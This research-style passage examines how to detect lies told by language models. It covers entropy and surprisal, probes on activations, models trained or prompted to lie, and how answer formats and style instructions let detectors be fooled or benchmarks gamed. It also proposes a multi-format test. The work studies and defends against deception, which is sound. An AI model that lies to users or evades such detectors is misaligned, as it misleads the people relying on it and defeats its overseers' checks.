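*An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs* attributes most of this effect to there being many more ways to lie than to tell the truth, and suggests testing two-choice tasks. The table shows that the number of possible lies is enough to explain the higher entropy, but this number doesn't so easily explain why the answer emerged in later layers. If that delay remained with only one possible lie, it would be better evidence that lying takes models extra processing, much as it takes people extra effort.

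*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on three datasets and found that entropy was sometimes higher for deceptive responses and sometimes lower, with standardised differences from −0.98 to 0.47. This does not contradict Dombrowski and Corlouer, because Kumar collected activations at the last token of the response. By then the model has already produced its lie, and entropy reflects only what might come next.

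Entropy can also change without any lying. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* describes a two-choice task with no correct answer, in which several models raised or lowered their certainty when instructed to. Different instructions for lying and telling the truth could therefore change entropy even when L is 1.

Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), evidence in the models' written reasoning supported the claim that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors generally did better on more capable models when the lies came from a prompt. But every detector based on answer probabilities or internal activations did much worse when the lies came from training.

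The effective number of lies may explain part of the drop for detectors that use probabilities. A model trained to give a particular false answer resembles a person with a rehearsed lie, because its lie may be as probable as the truth would have been, even if the question is open. Comparing the surprisal of prompted and trained lies on the same questions could test this.

### Repeated answers and written reasoning

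Another way to look for lies is to ask a model the same question many times, on the theory that a true answer stays the same. In the example where the model puts 95% of its probability on lies, two independent answers match 91% of the time with one possible lie, 30% with three and 2% with 50. Honest answers match about 90% of the time in every case. Inconsistency would therefore seem to reveal lies in an open task but not in a true/false task, though a model that doesn't know the answer would also be inconsistent.

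A model whose conversation has been reset has no earlier lie to repeat, so its answers can vary more than a person's would. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the answers should be identical however many lies are possible. Researchers should report how the software chose tokens, and count changes from true to false separately from changes between lies.

The length of the reasoning that many models write before they answer is an imperfect substitute for response time, because it can grow for reasons other than having to choose between lies. A list of options can also lengthen an honest model's reasoning, because there are more options to discuss. Lying adds text even when only one lie is possible. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it was supposed to lie, and then answered "Rome". The sentence about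 having to lie would be just as long in a true/false task.

The prompt can determine how long the reasoning is. GPT-3.5 was following a worked example in the prompt that contained the same three steps. To use length as evidence about choosing, a researcher would need to include honest questions with several acceptable answers and leave such examples out of the prompt.

### What a classifier learns from each format

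A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Campbell and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones while the model was answering honestly, then applied them while it was lying. In the early and middle layers, some probes were still about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, many fell to as low as 10%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first works out whether the statement is true and then reverses the result. But a late probe might be detecting the word the model is about to write. For a true statement, that word is "True" in the honest condition and "False" in the lying one, so a probe that had learned to recognise the coming word would be wrong almost every time the model lied. These explanations are hard to separate in a true/false task with fixed labels. An open question, such as what the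 capital of Australia is, would help because the model can't get from "Canberra" to "Sydney" just by reversing a true/false judgement.

They also copied the activity of 46 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from the honest condition into the lying one. This raised accuracy on science statements from 4.4% to 83%. These heads influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they affect the decision to lie or only the choice between two words.

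Huan and colleagues found what looks more like a model constructing a lie. Chat models process a few formatting tokens with no content between the question and the reply. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the intermediate layers at those positions. Disabling parts of the early and middle layers there often made the model tell the truth, and the researchers did not find the same pattern when the model answered honestly.

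They conclude that the model uses these positions specifically for lying. However, lying in response to that question requires the model to choose among several possible answers, while answering honestly does not. A better-matched control would ask the model to truthfully name any city in Australia, which also requires a choice. If the candidate answers appeared at the same positions, the activity there would have more to do with choosing than with lying.

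Probes can also learn features other than lying. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), earlier probes have responded to negation, the probability of the text, situations associated with deception, and writing style. Some gave reversed results when the relationship between such a feature and lying reversed.

The answer format can give a probe superficial cues for telling lies from truths. If all the statements in a true/false test are true, every lie is "False", and a probe can score perfectly by recognising that word. In a multiple-choice test where the truth is usually option A, it can score well by recognising the other letters. Answers to open questions have no fixed labels, but lies may still be longer or less probable than truths, and a probe could use those differences instead.

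*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on bare true and false statements, including negated versions, and can struggle with conversations. The researchers therefore trained another version on the same statements, presented as a model's replies to a request for a fact. Another detector asks the model a follow-up question and reads its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Users should check that it does better than recording which word the model wrote.

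A probe may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Kumar's probes distinguished honest from deceptive prompts with an AUC of at least .998. They did about as well when the model disobeyed and gave the true answer. For the largest model, the AUC was 1.000 when it lied as instructed and .998 when it didn't. If such a probe gave similar scores in two formats, it might only have detected the same instruction twice.

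Instructions to write in a particular style, such as a pirate's, reduced the average AUC for the largest model to .485, which is no better than guessing. Adding four styles to the training data raised it to .983 on four other styles. Varying the answer format during training might also help. Anthropic has tested detectors on lies that open-weight models produced themselves in 12 settings. A similar study could train a detector on true/false questions and test it on open ones.

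### Three versions of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. It measures truthfulness rather than lying, since a false answer may be a misconception the model picked up from its training text. It is still useful here because it has open, multiple-choice and two-choice versions.

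In the open version, "No comment" counts as true. Huan and colleagues' formula would count it as a lie, and Ren and colleagues would count it as neither true nor a lie. The best model in the original study avoided false statements on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The other 37% were true but uninformative, and a forced choice would have made the model pick an answer to those questions.

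The original multiple-choice score is the total probability of the listed true answers divided by the total probability of all the listed answers, so it depends on how many true and false answers are listed. With three true and five false answers, all equally probable, the score is 37.5%. Adding two rewordings of a misconception already on the list, each as probable as the other answers, would lower the same model's score to 30%.

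A later version of TruthfulQA pairs one true answer with four or five false ones. Researchers often show all of them to the model, and several of the false answers may mean the same thing. A model can then score well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes the creators' response, a version with two choices per question. They selected one false answer for each question and tried to match its length and format to the true one. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the two-choice version than on the longer lists, which they take as a sign that the extra options did not help much.

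That conclusion is too strong, because guessing is also easier with two choices. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers. If it guesses the rest, it scores 85% with two choices and 76% with five. If picking the odd one out instead gives it half of the unknown answers in the five-choice version, it scores 85% there too. A model could therefore gain a lot from the weakness without scoring higher on the longer list. It would be better to correct the scores for guessing before comparing them.

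Reducing the list to two answers doesn't remove every clue either. *Judging by the cover* describes a classifier that distinguishes true answers from false ones in the two-choice version without using the question. It uses six features of the answers' text, including negations, hedging and word count.

### One model, two formats

Kumar's data include lies that models were instructed to tell in answer to both open and multiple-choice questions. About two-thirds of the questions in one dataset were open questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The rest came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table shows, for all but the smallest model, how often the reply did not contain the true answer when the model was told to lie.

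| Gemma 3 model | Open questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 72% | 34% |
| 12B | 79% | 39% |
| 27B | 68% | 49% |

*The figures for open questions combine Kumar's two sources. The model names give the number of parameters in billions.*

Kumar suggests that the multiple-choice format makes it harder to produce a plausible wrong answer. This is surprising because the format supplies three wrong answers, and a model that picked at random would choose one of them 75% of the time.

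The scoring may explain part of the gap. A program checked only whether the reply contained the text of the true answer, so "not Paris but Rome" would count as a failure to lie. Conversely, when a model correctly said that *South Pacific* is set in World War II, the program counted the reply as a lie because the expected text was "WWII". Wrong answers to questions that a model could not answer also counted as lies, which would mostly raise the rates for open questions. And the two formats used different questions, so this comparison has the same weakness as the early studies of people.

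*Study 1b this one weird trick does not cause incorrectness* switches from multiple-choice to true/false questions to test whether wrong answers early in a conversation lead to more wrong answers later. Its pre-registered hypotheses were that the true/false format would lower accuracy and strengthen the effect of earlier errors. The study is about errors rather than instructed lies.

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the number of options. Kumar's uses different questions, and the two-choice TruthfulQA changes the wording of the false answers.

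### A test that anyone with access to a model could run

A researcher can ask a language model about the same fact in every format by erasing the conversation between questions. The questions about one fact might look like this:

| Format | Example | Possible lies | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?" and the same for Sydney | 1 | 2 |
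| Two-choice | "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney?" | 1 | 2 |
| Four-choice | The same with Melbourne and Perth added | 3 | 4 |
| Eight-choice | The same with four more cities | 7 | 8 |
| Open | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Many | 1 |

Each list has several versions, which together put every answer in every position once. A model that always picks the second option will be right exactly once per set of versions, while one that lies successfully will never be right. The lists of two, four and eight options differ only in length. The true/false version shows the effect of the labels, and the open version shows the effect of removing the list.

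Each version needs three instructions: to answer honestly, to lie to the user, and to give a wrong answer. If the last two produce the same results, the intent to mislead someone has no measurable added effect. Three hundred facts would require 15,300 prompts, or 153,000 replies if each prompt is run ten times.

The test should use questions that the model answered correctly every time in an earlier open-ended round. The honest condition should be run separately, because accuracy on these questions in the earlier round is perfect by selection. Another preliminary round can collect the model's own lies, and the most common ones can serve as the false options. This keeps the lists of options from filling up with answers the model would never give.

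The researcher should sort replies into true, false, refused and vague, and record both the total probability of all false answers and the probability of the answer given. If the model spreads its lies evenly, surprisal should rise by about 1.6 bits from the two-choice to the four-choice version and by another 1.2 bits with eight choices. If the total probability of lying stays the same, the rise comes from the number of available answers. The researcher could also ask the model to answer honestly and name any Australian city from a list containing one foreign city and one, three or seven Australian cities. This would show how much surprisal rises when a truthful model has to choose among several true answers.

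To test a detector, the researcher would train it on one format and apply it to the others. A detector that works on true/false questions but fails on two-choice lists has probably learned the labels, since both formats have only one possible lie. If it works on both of these formats but fails on longer lists, the number of answers is a more likely cause of the failure.

### Where the comparison with response times breaks down

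People take time to choose between lies, but a model does the same amount of computing for each token whether it has one possible lie or 50. Differences in reply speed mostly reflect the reply's length and how busy the computers are. Entropy and surprisal don't measure effort either, because they describe how a model distributes probability among possible tokens.

By definition, surprisal rises with the logarithm of the number of equally likely lies, so finding that curve in a model would not support Hick's law for human liars. Their delays in the colour-naming experiments looked closer to fixed.

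Practice also affects people and models differently. Over many trials in a two-colour block, people may learn to swap one colour for the other. A model that starts each question in a new conversation can't learn this during the test, although it may have learned to reverse "true" and "false" in training. If the researcher leaves earlier questions in the conversation, the model can copy the pattern of its previous answers, and the order of the questions matters, as it does with people.
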